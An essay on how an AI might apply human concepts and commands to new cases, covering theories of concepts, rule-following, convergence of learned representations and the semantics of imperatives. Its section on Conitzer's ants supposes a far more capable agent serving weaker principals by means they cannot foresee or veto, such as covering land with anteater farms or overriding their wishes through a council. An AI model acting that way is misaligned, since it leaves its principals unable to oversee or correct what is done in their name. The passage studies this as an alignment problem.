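Even if we knew what makes the word "mother" refer to mothers, an AI at the burning building would still have to work out which of the women inside is the speaker's mother. Its programmers have never heard of her, so it can't look her up in a list of examples. It needs a way to apply the word to people nobody has told it about. With "harm", the new cases can be much stranger. An AI that invents a material or a new way of running a hospital has to judge whether the result harms anyone, and there may be no similar earlier case.

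People do this with their concepts. A concept here is the body of knowledge a mind uses to sort things under a word. Several well-known accounts of what that knowledge consists of can imply different answers about the same new case.

### Definitions, prototypes, exemplars and theories

The oldest account is that concepts are definitions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, the theory gives every complex concept a set of conditions such that, in any possible situation, something is a member if and only if it meets all of them. If "mother" and "harm" had such definitions, a programmer could type them in and the problem of new cases would largely disappear.

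Even familiar concepts like "mother" are hard to define. "The woman who gave birth to you" leaves out adoptive mothers, and "the woman who brought you up" includes some aunts. A surrogate can carry an embryo that grew from another woman's egg and hand the baby to a third woman, who raises it. Before fertility clinics existed, the woman who supplied the egg was always the woman who gave birth, so nobody had to decide which of the two made someone a mother. "Harm" is also hard to define. If harming someone means making them worse off, then a runner who wins a race harms the runner-up.

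Experiments also count against definitions, at least as an account of how people sort things quickly. People recognise an animal as a bird much faster if it has many of the features typical of birds. If they were checking a list of conditions that every bird meets equally well, it's hard to see why a robin should be quicker than a penguin. (A defender can reply that the definition decides what is a bird and that people use a shortcut to recognise one.)

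Psychologists responded with three other accounts, which treat concepts as prototypes, exemplars or theories. A prototype is statistical knowledge about a category, such as which features are typical of dogs. Exemplars are memories of particular members, such as Fido and Rover. A theory, in this sense, is knowledge of causes and functions. If a guest at a party jumps into the swimming pool fully dressed, we may conclude that she is drunk. She needn't resemble any drunk person we have met, because we are looking for the best explanation of what she did.

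An invented example shows how the accounts differ. A gardener gives potted plants different amounts of water. The plants that get 0 and 10 litres a week die, and those that get 2.5 and 3.5 litres do well. The harmful amounts form category A and the harmless ones category B. Is 0.5 litres a week harmful?

A prototype rule compares the new amount with the average of each category. The average of A is 5 and the average of B is 3, so 0.5 is 4.5 away from A's average and 2.5 away from B's. The rule puts 0.5 in B, among the harmless amounts.

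The best-known exemplar model is Robert Nosofsky's. In this model, as *The generalized context model* (2012) explains, people store individual examples and classify a new object by its similarity to them. Similarity falls off steeply with distance, typically as exp(−distance), and the model adds up the similarities for each category:

A: exp(−0.5) + exp(−9.5) ≈ 0.61

B: exp(−2) + exp(−3) ≈ 0.19

This rule puts 0.5 in A. If people choose each category in proportion to its total, they will call the amount harmful about 77% of the time. The plant that got no water accounts for almost all of this result, and the one that drowned has little effect.

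This answer depends on how quickly similarity fades with distance, as well as on remembering individual plants. The distances from 0.5 to the members of A add up to 10, and the distances to the members of B add up to 5, so a rule that chose the category with the smaller total would choose B. A version of the exemplar rule in which similarity fades more slowly also shows this dependence.

| Rule | A (harmful) | B (harmless) | Verdict on 0.5 litres |
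|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the average (smaller wins) | 4.5 | 2.5 | Harmless |
| Sum of exp(−distance) (larger wins) | 0.61 | 0.19 | Harmful |
| Sum of exp(−distance ÷ 5) (larger wins) | 1.05 | 1.22 | Harmless |

The prototype rule does badly here. It even classifies 0 litres as harmless, though the gardener saw the plant given that amount die. Both exemplar rules classify all four known plants correctly but disagree about the fifth.

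A gardener who understands the plant may disagree with all of these rules. If she knows that roots rot only when they stand in water, and that this pot drains up to 8 litres a week, she will call 7 litres harmless. The prototype rule and the steeper exemplar rule both classify it as harmful, because the nearest known plant on one side of 7 litres is the drowned one and neither rule uses information about drainage. An AI that had to avoid harming the plants would need to know which of these ways of judging new amounts its owner had in mind, or which is correct, and four results aren't enough to determine either.

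### Machery's case against "concept"

Most psychologists treated prototypes, exemplars and theories as rival accounts of what concepts are. In *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, a summary of his 2009 book, the philosopher Edouard Machery argues that people have all three, that the three have little in common, and that psychologists should probably stop using the word "concept".

He starts from a definition that he thinks psychologists already use implicitly. A concept of dogs is a body of information about dogs that people keep in long-term memory and retrieve by default when they classify, reason or talk about dogs. Everything else they know about dogs is background knowledge. We agree that a cheetah can outrun a man without considering cheetahs that are one day old or have arthritis, so some knowledge of cheetahs seems to come to mind by default. In an experiment by Lawrence Barsalou,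 people took about as long to confirm that skunks stink after reading about a skunk under a willow as after reading about one that had stunk up the neighbourhood. But they confirmed that a roof can be walked on faster when the sentence they had read mentioned a repairman on the roof. The smell therefore seems to be part of the concept of a skunk, while the fact that roofs can be walked on seems to be background knowledge.

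People know typical features of dogs (a prototype), remember particular dogs (exemplars) and understand a little about how dogs work (a theory). Machery goes further and claims that these are separate concepts, each of which people retrieve by default and often use in a process of its own. He reviews thirty years of experiments on how people classify things and draw conclusions about them. Prototypes best explain some of the results, exemplars explain others, and theories explain still others. For example, people who know that one category has a property often judge whether another has it by how similar the two categories are. But landscapers, taxonomists and park workers who were asked about trees often relied on ideas about what might cause a tree to have the property.

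Machery's test for a natural kind is close to Boyd's, and he argues that concepts fail it because prototypes, exemplars and theories contain different sorts of knowledge, are used in different processes, and are probably acquired in different ways. All three are bodies of knowledge in long-term memory, but he replies that psychologists picked them out by this feature, so it can't count as a discovery about them. His reason for dropping the word "concept" is practical. The *Review of Machery, 'Doing Without Concepts'* quotes him as saying that psychologists who talked about prototypes, exemplars and theories instead would see that they have to describe each one and explain how the mind organises the processes that use them.

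Hybrid theories accept most of this evidence but treat the three bodies of knowledge as parts of one concept. Machery replies that two pieces of knowledge belong to separate concepts if retrieving one doesn't make the other easier to retrieve, or if they lead to conflicting judgements and the person treats both as equally authoritative. Someone may believe that grandmothers have grey hair and that a grandmother is the mother of a parent. When she meets a young-looking grandmother, she gives up the belief about hair, so both beliefs can be parts of one concept.

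Machery and Selja Seppälä looked for cases in which people make two conflicting judgements and give up neither. They found that between 20% and 80% of participants, depending on the sentences, accepted both "in a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "in a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". Many also accepted that whales both are and are not fish, in a sense. Machery suggests that people retrieve their theory of tomatoes for one sentence and their prototype for the other, though he allows for other explanations. The evidence seems fairly weak, because "in a sense" invites people to look for two senses, and they may find them in the word "fruit", which botanists and cooks use differently. Someone with a single concept of tomatoes could then accept both sentences.

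Other critics question whether several systems are needed to explain the experiments. Nosofsky and Johansen, in *Exemplar-based accounts of "multiple-system" phenomena in perceptual categorization*, show that a single exemplar model can reproduce many results that other psychologists had credited to rules or prototypes. If they are right, a result that seems to come from a prototype may come from stored examples. But their account covers how people classify things they perceive, and it does little to explain how the tree experts reason about causes.

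Löhr (2023), in *Are concepts a natural kind?*, objects to how Machery counts kinds. Psychologists can compare bodies of information by their content, by the processes that use them, by how their pieces connect in memory, or by what they enable people to do. Machery relies on content and process because those explain why people recognise typical birds more quickly. Löhr thinks the connections matter more, and that prototypes, exemplars and theories don't differ in any relevant way in how their pieces connect. He also rejects the restriction to knowledge that people retrieve by default, which he thinks Machery's whole argument depends on.

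Daniel Weiskopf agrees with Machery that concepts come in several types, and adds ideals and norms to the list. *The plurality of concepts* (Weiskopf 2009) argues that context determines which type a person uses. He denies that psychologists should therefore drop the word "concept". *The theoretical indispensability of concepts* (Weiskopf 2020) argues that concepts are a functional kind, which scientists identify by what its members do. Creatures with concepts can think about things they aren't perceiving, bring together information from different areas, and combine ideas in new ways without limit. The visual system may store prototypes too, but those don't combine freely with other thoughts, and a psychologist who had only the word "prototype" couldn't state the difference. Weiskopf adds that Machery defines concepts by their part in "higher" cognition, and that the obvious way to define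 higher cognition is as cognition that involves concepts.

*Concepts as Pluralistic Hybrids* tries to combine the two replies by proposing that concepts have several parts and also come in several types. The choice between these views matters less to a programmer than to a psychologist. All sides accept that people use different sorts of knowledge to apply one word, so a machine that learned only the typical features of harm would miss some of what people mean by "harm." Machery's argument doesn't show that the machine needs three learning procedures, since a single procedure might learn to give the answers that people reach in several ways. He finds that even in people, a single process seems to draw on all three types when it combines concepts into a more complex one.

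It would still matter which sort of knowledge a speaker was using. Reasoning out loud seems to push people towards theories, and unfamiliar categories push them towards exemplars. So people who label examples of harm for an AI might draw the line differently when they answer quickly than when they have to explain themselves. They would also differ from each other. Barsalou found that different people's judgements of how typical things are correlated at only about 0.5, compared with about 0.8 when the same person answered twice.

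### Why past use fits many rules

The two exemplar rules gave the same result for every plant the gardener had seen but different results for the next one. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke argued that the same problem arises for every word, because its past uses fit multiple rules that give different results for new cases.

He imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. She works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, *quus*. Quus gives the sum of two numbers if both are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise. All her earlier answers fit both functions, but if she meant quus, she should have answered 5 this time.

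She might reply that she learned to add by counting out two heaps together, and that this method gives 125. But she has only ever counted small heaps, and the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. She might say instead that she was always disposed to answer 125. Kripke objects that some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies, so she has no disposition to add them. He also objects that she is disposed to make mistakes, and an account of what she means has to distinguish her mistakes from her correct answers. The sceptic concludes that no fact about her makes it true that she meant plus.

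Willard Van Orman Quine had raised a related problem about translation in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean *rabbit*, *undetached part of a rabbit* or *brief stage in the life of a rabbit*, because whenever one of these is present, so are the others. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but first she has to translate "the same", and she can adjust that translation to fit any of the three meanings. Quine thought that no further evidence would show which meaning was correct, and that there was no fact about which one was.

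If Kripke's sceptic and Quine are right, nobody can build an AI that recovers the one rule behind a speaker's use of "harm", because there isn't one. This may matter less in practice than it seems to. Nearly everyone who has learned arithmetic answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57, and Kripke himself thought that we count someone as meaning plus when her answers agree with the community's. An AI could aim to apply "harm" to new cases as people would, without settling what makes their use of the word correct. The hardest cases would then be those where people disagree or have no settled usage.

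That still leaves the problem of how a machine can learn to apply words to new cases as we do. Children see a finite number of examples, yet they nearly always learn plus rather than quus. David Lewis suggested in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that the world helps determine what words mean. Some properties are natural, meaning that they mark real similarities between things, while others are gerrymandered. When a word's use fits several meanings equally well, the word means the most natural of them. On this view, "plus" means plus partly because addition is a more natural function than quus. If people and machines both tend to learn natural properties, a machine might pick up our categories from a few examples, as a child does.

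### Categories that the world might supply

John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, has made this hope more precise. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different learners in the same world will arrive at roughly the same categories, because the world's structure makes those categories useful to almost any of them. He and a co-author apply the idea to words in the post *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, and their test on iris flowers relies on a theorem about when two learners' categories have to match.

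The theorem has three conditions. Both learners must make the same predictions about new observations. Within each category, the features must be independent of one another, so that once you know a flower's type, knowing its petal length doesn't help you predict its petal width. And each learner must be able to identify the category with any one feature missing. If these conditions hold, each learner's category label almost completely determines the other's, even if they store the labels differently. The child in the earlier argument could then learn a word from about one example, because she would already have the category and would only have to attach the word to it.

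The last two conditions can hold approximately. Based on the errors in the iris test, knowing a flower's group in one run should leave at most 0.37 bits of uncertainty about its group in the other, or 0.44 bits in the opposite direction. The measured value was 0.22 bits, within both limits. But the calculation left out the condition that the two runs' predictions agree, because the authors had no way to allow for differences between them. The theorem also assumes that both learners describe the world with the same features. That match needs an explanation too, which Wentworth thinks probably ends with a shared sense of which things are near each other in space and time.

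Dogs plausibly meet the condition about missing features, since a dog is still easy to recognize with its ears covered. Mothers are a harder case, because nothing about a woman's face or clothes shows whether she is the speaker's mother or aunt, although memories, documents and genes may. "Harm" seems harder still, since people who agree about every physical effect of an action can disagree about whether it was a harm. The hypothesis is most convincing for categories whose members have much in common, but a command to an AI is likely to depend on other kinds of categories too.

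Loosemore reached a similar conclusion from his preferred kind of architecture, in which a very large number of weak constraints define each concept. He argued that a mistake in a few constraints makes almost no difference, so two minds built this way should converge on the same concepts. He did not expect a machine's concept to match ours for years and then turn out to cover something dreadful. A reader replied that this works only if the errors in the constraints are largely independent, which he doubted. If a machine learned all its constraints from the same unrepresentative examples, many of the constraints could be wrong in the same direction.

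### Matching one network's map to another's

Researchers can use neural networks to test for convergence on a larger scale than they can with flowers. They can treat a text's embedding, the list of numbers a model assigns to the text, as a point in space. If the world determines the categories, separately trained models should arrange the same texts in similar patterns.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued that as networks improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one learns from pictures and another from text. They tested this on captioned pictures by measuring how often pictures that a vision model represented as similar had captions that a language model also represented as similar. The overlap grew as the language models got better, but it reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.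 They left open whether that should count as strong or weak.

Jha, Zhang, Shmatikov and colleagues (2025) set a more demanding test in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* by trying to translate one model's embeddings into another's without having both models' embeddings of any text. This is like lining up two unlabeled star charts, drawn at different angles, from the pattern alone. Their program learns to convert each model's embeddings into a common space, and from there into the other model's space. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and the program learns to make them harder to distinguish. The program also has to preserve the distances between embeddings, and an embedding translated there and back has to end up roughly where it started.

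For the best pairs of models, the translated points had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 would mean they pointed in exactly the same direction. In the best cases, the program also matched every one of more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings to its counterpart. It had no paired examples to learn from, so it could only do this if the two models had arranged their texts in very similar patterns. In *mini-vec2vec*, Guy Dar (2025) found that a much simpler linear translation could also work, which suggests that some of these spaces differ by little more than a rotation.

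Later work casts doubt on the broader claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that common measures of similarity tend to rise with the size of the networks, even when the networks have nothing in common. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text still placed some of the same items near each other, but the distances between those items did not match.

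In the plant example, the same plants were closest to the new one under both exemplar rules, but the rules gave opposite answers because similarity faded with distance at different rates. Similarly, two networks might both represent a case of manipulation as close to persuasion and coercion, but one might classify it as persuasion and the other as coercion.

The translations may also succeed because embedding models learn by similar methods from overlapping collections of human writing, which already sorts the world into human categories. That would be good news for anyone who wants a machine to share our categories, at least while it keeps learning from us. But the agreement would then be poor evidence that a machine which learned physics and biology from its own instruments would end up with the same categories. Two machines that agree with each other may also disagree with people about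 an unusual case, since average agreement over thousands of ordinary texts can be high even when the results for a few strange ones are badly wrong.

### Contents that match no human concept

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think an AI could have contents that no human concept matches. In an example from their *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), researchers who want to know why people in a community are dying younger give an AI medical records, weather reports, crime statistics, traffic data and much else. The AI finds a crucial factor, and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be a disease that nobody has named yet, or it might be a cause that fits none of our categories, so that we would struggle even to say what sort of thing we were looking for.

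In this example, people at least know that the machine is sorting things into a category, and they might learn the category from enough instances. Cappelen and Dever's second example is a map-making AI that is free to redesign its own methods. Over time it adopts projections that no person would find natural, mixes spatial relations with political ones, and uses symbols whose meaning depends on all the others. Eventually people might not even recognise its output as a map. Even when an AI prints familiar words, such as "Lucie is high risk", it might be using them to express something else.

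Some philosophers, following Donald Davidson, doubt that a language nobody can translate could be meaningful. Cappelen and Dever reply that we might see that a creature was sorting things intelligently and still have no category of our own that sorts them the same way. Methods of translation also usually rely on working out what a speaker believes and wants, and an AI may have no beliefs or desires.

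They suggest two ways to cope. People could build a bridge by finding a content of their own that does a similar job. "Ouch" doesn't state anything, but someone who hears it as "I am in pain" will get by well enough. Or they could adopt the alien content. They might introduce the word "gloobish" for whatever feature makes the machine's red light flash. Introducing the word is easy, but they would learn nothing about the feature by doing so. To acquire the concept, they would need "gloobish" to mean what the machine means, and nobody knows what would bring that about.

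Cappelen and Dever call much of this exploratory, and they argue only that alien contents are possible. The translations between embedding models are some evidence that today's systems haven't drifted far from one another. But those systems learned from human text, whereas the map-maker drifts because it stops depending on human conventions.

### Conitzer's ants

A system could share every human concept and still face this problem if it had options that those concepts don't fit. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligence would have such options. Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could think of, so he asks how ants might have directed humans. He assumes that the ants can get whatever arrangement they choose, and that the humans will do what the ants want, as the ants' own concepts define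 it. He then writes imaginary memoirs by humans who live under different arrangements.

In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They are good at these tasks and never study anything else, so when a disease kills the ants, the humans don't know what to do. In another memoir, the humans have more freedom and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms so they can release the animals beside the colonies and spear them. The ants could not have ruled this out in advance, and no one could explain it to them afterwards.

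Restrictions prevent the farms but also most of the help. Humans allowed only to pass on information can tell the ants where food is, but can't explain infection. Humans allowed to take only actions that ants would recognise can lead a sick ant away from the colony. They can't develop an antifungal, because that is too far from anything an ant could understand, so the colonies collapse.

In a more generous arrangement, the ant hill is sacred and the humans are free to change everything else. They fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect the ants on Earth. The ants might have liked to live on other planets, but they can't, because that would require slightly different hills.

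The argument depends on the size of the gap between AI and human understanding, and Conitzer discusses several cases where it might not apply. An AI might be smarter than people in every field, yet a gifted person could still grasp anything it understands, given a lifetime of study and some help. People could then take a useful part in its decisions. An AI might also be dangerous because it is fast or good at engineering, without understanding anything more deeply than we do. He thinks much current AI safety research is aimed at systems like these, and he considers it valuable for that reason.

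Conitzer doubts that human understanding has no serious limits. He points to quantum physics, which people still don't grasp intuitively after a century of work. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because physicists use quantum mechanics with great success and can explain to each other what an experiment will do. An ant can't do anything comparable with infectious disease. People can also extend their concepts when something new turns up, as they did when surrogacy forced courts to decide which woman was the mother. The judges in those cases understood what had happened and could argue about it, which Conitzer's ants can't do.

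In the last memoir, the humans try to get round this with a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which works out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The Council decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Its members disagree about this and can't ask the ants. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that could understand it would no longer be much like an ant. If the Council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for ants.

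## Commands and how they differ from descriptions

A machine that applies "door" and "open" exactly as its owner does must still respond differently to "You will open the door" and "Open the door." Both sentences are about the hearer opening the door, but the first is a prediction and the second is usually an order. Philosophers call this a difference in force, meaning what an utterance does with its content. If the machine doesn't open the door, the prediction is false. The machine has also failed to carry out the order, but that doesn't make the order false.

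Most languages mark the difference between commands and descriptions in their grammar. Kaufmann (2019) explains in *Imperatives* that English drops the subject, Japanese changes the verb and Korean puts a particle at the end of the sentence. Linguists call these sentence forms moods, and the mood typical of orders is the imperative. Mood is only a rough guide to force, which is what a speaker uses a sentence to do. "You have to close that door now" is a statement in form, but people use it to give orders, and "get well soon" is an imperative but not an order.

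### Truth, compliance and the shopping list

Many theories of meaning start from a statement's truth conditions, the circumstances in which it is true, but it makes no sense to answer "Close the window!" with "That's true." The nearest equivalent for a command is its compliance conditions, which are what must happen for the hearer to have obeyed it. Roberts (2023), in *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics*, calls them realization conditions. The compliance condition of "Close the window!" is that the hearer closes the window, which is also the truth condition of "You will close the window."

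Commands and descriptions differ in what is at fault when the words don't match the world. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) retells Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list. If a shopping list includes eggs and the bag has none, the fault is in the bag, and the shopper should go back for them. If the list is instead an inventory of the bag, the fault is in the list, and someone should cross out "eggs". Philosophers say the two lists have different directions of fit, even if their words are identical. A machine that mistook the command "the kitchen clean by six" for a description would predict a clean kitchen at six instead of cleaning it.

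In 1967 Erik Stenius proposed that a statement and the matching command share a core, which he called the sentence radical, and differ only in the rule for using it. Speakers should utter the statement only if the core is true, while hearers should respond to the command by making the core true. Without the second rule, a machine could know exactly what would count as obeying "Open the door" and have no more reason to open it than to keep it shut.

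Compliance is also less clear-cut than truth, since it can depend partly on what the speaker left unsaid. Greenawalt (1997), in *From the Bottom Up*, imagines a basketball coach whose team is three points ahead with 24 seconds left. She tells the players not to shoot and to run out the clock. One player finds herself unguarded under the basket and takes a shot she almost never misses. Greenawalt says that if the coach wasn't thinking of such easy shots, the player has departed from the instruction without disobeying it.

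### Ross's paradox

An argument is valid, on the usual definition, if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Commands aren't true or false, so by this definition no valid argument can contain one. But "Keep all your promises; you promised to feed the cat; so feed the cat" looks valid. The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen pointed out this conflict, now known as Jørgensen's dilemma, in the 1930s. Either inference doesn't depend on truth, or the argument about the cat isn't an inference.

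One way out is to put compliance in the place of truth. A command would then follow from others if anyone who complied with those would also comply with it. The argument about the cat passes this test, since nobody can keep all her promises without feeding the cat. In 1941 the legal philosopher Alf Ross showed that a much worse argument passes too:

1. "You posted the letter" entails "You posted the letter or you burned it", because an "or" statement is true if either part is.
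2. In the same way, a hearer can comply with "Post the letter or burn it" by doing either.
3. So anyone who complies with "Post the letter" also complies with "Post the letter or burn it".
4. By the proposed test, the second command therefore follows from the first.
5. But the second command allows the hearer to burn the letter.

According to Aloni and Ciardelli's *A Semantics for Imperatives* (2011), if "Post the letter" implied "Post the letter or burn it", someone told only to post the letter would be justified in burning it.

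Ross distinguished between a command being satisfied and being in force, and the test only tracks satisfaction. Kaufmann illustrates the difference with "Jump out of the window, and land on the mattress." Anyone who satisfies this command has jumped out of the window, but the speaker may be quite unwilling to say "Jump out of the window" on its own. A machine that treated each half as a separate order might jump even if the mattress had been moved.

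R. M. Hare defended the inference from "post the letter" to "post the letter or burn it" as valid but odd to say. Statements offer a good precedent. If you know that I posted the letter, it would be strange to tell people that I posted it or burned it, because you could have been more informative, but the statement would still be true. Starr (2020), in *A preference semantics for imperatives*, argues that this defence doesn't transfer to commands. To explain the oddness, Hare would need a principle that speakers should be as specific as they can about what they require of the hearer. But then a good inference between commands should preserve what is required, just as a good inference between statements preserves truth. This one doesn't, because "post the letter" requires posting and "post the letter or burn it" does not. Starr seems right at least about hearers who have to act on the conclusion,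 since a hearer who burns the letter disobeys the original command.

The paradox also arises outside imperatives. Ross noticed that "You should post the letter or burn it" also seems to leave the choice to the hearer. Georg Henrik von Wright found something similar with "may", since a host who says you may have tea or coffee seems to offer you either one. Part of the problem may therefore come from how "or" presents choices. Aloni and Ciardelli avoid the paradox in *A logical account of free choice imperatives* by treating an imperative as a partial specification of a set of options.

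### What an imperative changes

Roberts observes in *Conditional plans and imperatives* that linguists largely agree about the basic meaning of statements and questions but not about the meaning of imperatives. Four accounts show the range of disagreement: David Lewis's in "General Semantics" (1970), and those of the linguists Paul Portner and Magdalena Kaufmann and the philosopher William Starr.

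| Account | Takes | Returns for "Open the door" |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | The sentence and the situation in which someone utters it | True if the speaker is ordering the hearer to open the door, and false otherwise |
| Portner | The property of opening the door, and the hearer's to-do list | The same list with that property added |
| Kaufmann | The sentence, the relevant facts and a standard for ranking outcomes | The proposition that the hearer should open the door |
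| Starr | The information and preferences that the conversation takes for granted | The same information, with opening the door now ranked above not opening it |

Lewis wanted to keep truth conditions for every sentence, so he interpreted "Open the door" as "I order you to open the door". Ross's inference then fails, because a speaker who orders you to post a letter hasn't ordered you to post it or burn it. But the good inference seems to fail as well, because someone can order you to keep all your promises without ever having heard of the cat. The truth conditions also concern the wrong thing, whether the order was given rather than whether it was obeyed. If an officer orders a soldier to open the door and the soldier ignores him, the officer's sentence is true even though the door is still shut. Lewis saw that he couldn't treat statements this way, because "The earth is flat" is false,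 while "I assert that the earth is flat" is true whenever someone is asserting it.

Portner explains imperatives without truth conditions. On his account, participants in a conversation keep track of what they all take for granted, called the common ground, and of a to-do list for each person. Statements add to the common ground, and imperatives add to the hearer's to-do list. A rational hearer then acts to make as many items on the list true as possible. "Post the letter" adds one item. In Portner's treatment of "or", "Post the letter or burn it" adds two, and since the hearer can't do both, she has to choose. The first command gives her no such choice because it doesn't put burning the letter on the list.

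That solution works only if the two actions exclude each other. Starr imagines a parent who says, "Take out the trash or wash the dishes, or do both!" The child can do both, so there is no conflict to resolve, and Portner's account wrongly implies that she must do both.

Conditional commands are also awkward to put on a list. Suppose the new item is *if the temperature drops, the window is shut*. A hearer could complete it by turning up the heating so that the temperature never drops. Charlow argues in *Restricting and embedding imperatives* that Portner's account works well for unconditional commands but has trouble with conditional ones. He also argues that an early version of Kaufmann's account works for neither kind, though she designed it for conditional commands.

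Kaufmann thinks that "Open the door" means much the same as "You should open the door". Textbook logic counts "you should do it" as true if you do it in all the best outcomes available. If you post the letter in all of those outcomes, you also post it or burn it in all of them, so "You should post the letter" implies "You should post the letter or burn it", and Ross's paradox comes back. Kaufmann answers that adding an "or" isn't a valid step, even for statements. That is a bigger departure from ordinary logic than the problem of the letter seems to require. She also needs to explain why nobody can reply "That's true" to an imperative, if it expresses something true or false. She answers that imperatives come with conditions on their use, such as that the speaker counts as an authority on the matter, and that these conditions prevent the hearer from assessing the claim.

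Starr holds that the meaning of a sentence is the change it makes to a conversation. Statements change the shared information, and imperatives change the shared preferences. "Or" creates a separate version of the conversation for each alternative, so "Post the letter or burn it" produces one version in which posting is preferable and another in which burning is. "Post the letter" produces no version in which burning is preferable, so Ross's inference from "Post the letter" to "Post the letter or burn it" fails.

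Because the preferences rank outcomes that the shared information leaves open, Starr can also explain how news affects an order. Suppose a father tells his child to take out the trash or wash the dishes, and she finds that her brother emptied the bin last night. She now has to wash the dishes, though nobody has given her a new order. The same approach explains why "The door is open. Open the door!" sounds strange. Once everyone accepts that the door is open, no outcome remains in which the hearer opens it. If commands were kept on a separate to-do list, this one could be added without any problem, so the list wouldn't explain the strangeness.

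### Advice, biscuits and get-well cards

Many imperatives aren't orders. A New Yorker who tells a stranger to take the A-train to Harlem usually doesn't care whether the stranger goes. "Have a seat" is an invitation, and so is "Take another cookie", an example from Kaufmann's *Fine-tuning natural language imperatives*. An exasperated parent may say "go to that damn party" while hoping the teenager stays home. Someone who hears a crash may think "Please don't have broken another vase!", even though whatever happened is already over.

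These might be orders that convey something else indirectly, as the question "Can you pass me the salt?" conveys a request. Kaufmann tests this idea by looking at how people could report each remark. People can naturally say that someone requested the salt by asking whether her neighbour could pass it. When Kaufmann's son asks for chocolate and she replies "Finish your pasta", she can say that she refused him by ordering him to finish his pasta. But nobody would say that the New Yorker advised the stranger to take the A-train by ordering him to take it. If Kaufmann is right, the advice doesn't contain an order.

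This is a serious problem for Lewis's account. When a friend writes "Get well soon" on a card, "I order you to get well soon" is false, so the account would need a different hidden verb, such as "wish". For the offer of a biscuit, it would need "invite". Every imperative would then be ambiguous in half a dozen ways, and the same ambiguity would appear in many languages.

Portner divides the to-do list into parts for duties, for goals and for what the hearer would like. The offer of a biscuit can go in the part for what the hearer would like. The wish on the get-well card is harder to place, because a patient can't simply choose to recover. The same problem arises with a breakage that has already happened, since no one can now avoid it.

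Kaufmann's account does better here because the context supplies the standard for ranking outcomes, which may be the speaker's orders, the traveller's goals, the guest's tastes or the friend's wishes. If the standard is the friend's wishes, the best outcomes are those in which the patient recovers. Starr's account is similarly flexible, since he holds that an imperative's meaning doesn't settle its force. "Get well soon" can introduce a preference for recovery without making anyone responsible for bringing it about.

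The disadvantage of this flexibility is that the words alone no longer explain why "Shut the door" usually obliges the hearer to shut it, so the context has to. A machine that treated every imperative as an order would mistake an offer such as "Have a biscuit" for an order. To avoid such mistakes, it would need to know who has authority over it, and on what subjects.

### How statements and orders might come apart

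In *Convention* (1969), Lewis introduced signalling games and asked when a signal counts as an order. A sender sees which of two situations has occurred and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses between two actions. Both gain if the action suits the situation. Simulated players can begin with meaningless signals and learn to use them reliably by repeating what has worked. If they end up with one signal for a leopard and another for a hawk, the second might mean *there is a hawk* or *hide*, and nothing in the game favours either reading. Franke (2012), in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, describes such signals as hybrids of description and command.

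Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, separates commands from descriptions using Lewis's suggestion about who has to deliberate. A signal is a command if the sender works out what to do and the receiver just does it, and a description if the sender passes on information and the receiver works out what to do. Vervet monkeys respond immediately to their leopard call, so it looks like a command. At the snake call they stand up and look around before deciding what to do, so that call looks more like a description. California ground squirrels seem to have one call for birds of prey and another for predators on the ground, but they use the bird call for a ground predator that is already close, and the ground call for a bird that is still far away. Huttegger suggests that the first call is a command to run and the second is a description of a threat.

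In his first model, the players gain only if they choose the right action and the right one of them deliberates, which is the sender in one situation and the receiver in the other. Each player has 16 possible strategies, and only two combinations of them always succeed. Every simulated population ended up with one of those two, in which one signal is an order and the other is a statement. In a second model, the players got half the reward if they chose the right action but the wrong one of them deliberated. About 80% of the populations still developed one order and one statement. In the rest, the same player always deliberated, so the signals were either both orders or both statements. The distinction matters less as the penalty for letting the wrong player deliberate shrinks, and it disappears when there is no penalty.

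Kevin Zollman objected in 2011 that Huttegger's signals carry too much information, because anyone who hears one can infer both the situation and the action. Zollman thinks a listener should be able to infer only the situation from a statement and only the action from an order. He therefore used a game with one sender and two receivers, who have to do different things. For example, a lookout might be helping two hunters. If a deer comes from the north, the first hunter should chase it and the second should wait, and if it comes from the south, they should swap. The lookout can shout "north" to both and let each work out his part, or she can shout "chase" to one and "wait" to the other. A passer-by who overhears her shouting to one of the hunters would learn from "north" where the deer is but not what that hunter will do, and from "chase" what he will do but not where the deer is.

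In both models, each signal is a single unit, and neither model contains a pair like "you will open the door" and "open the door", which have the same content but different markers. Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, adds a marker by giving each message two parts. The sender sees two facts and the receiver sees a third. Sometimes the sender's facts are enough to determine the right action, but sometimes the receiver must also consider the third fact. In some codes the players can learn, one part of the message always stands for the same fact, and the other part shows whether the receiver can act immediately. Chen interprets this other part as the marker that distinguishes orders from statements.

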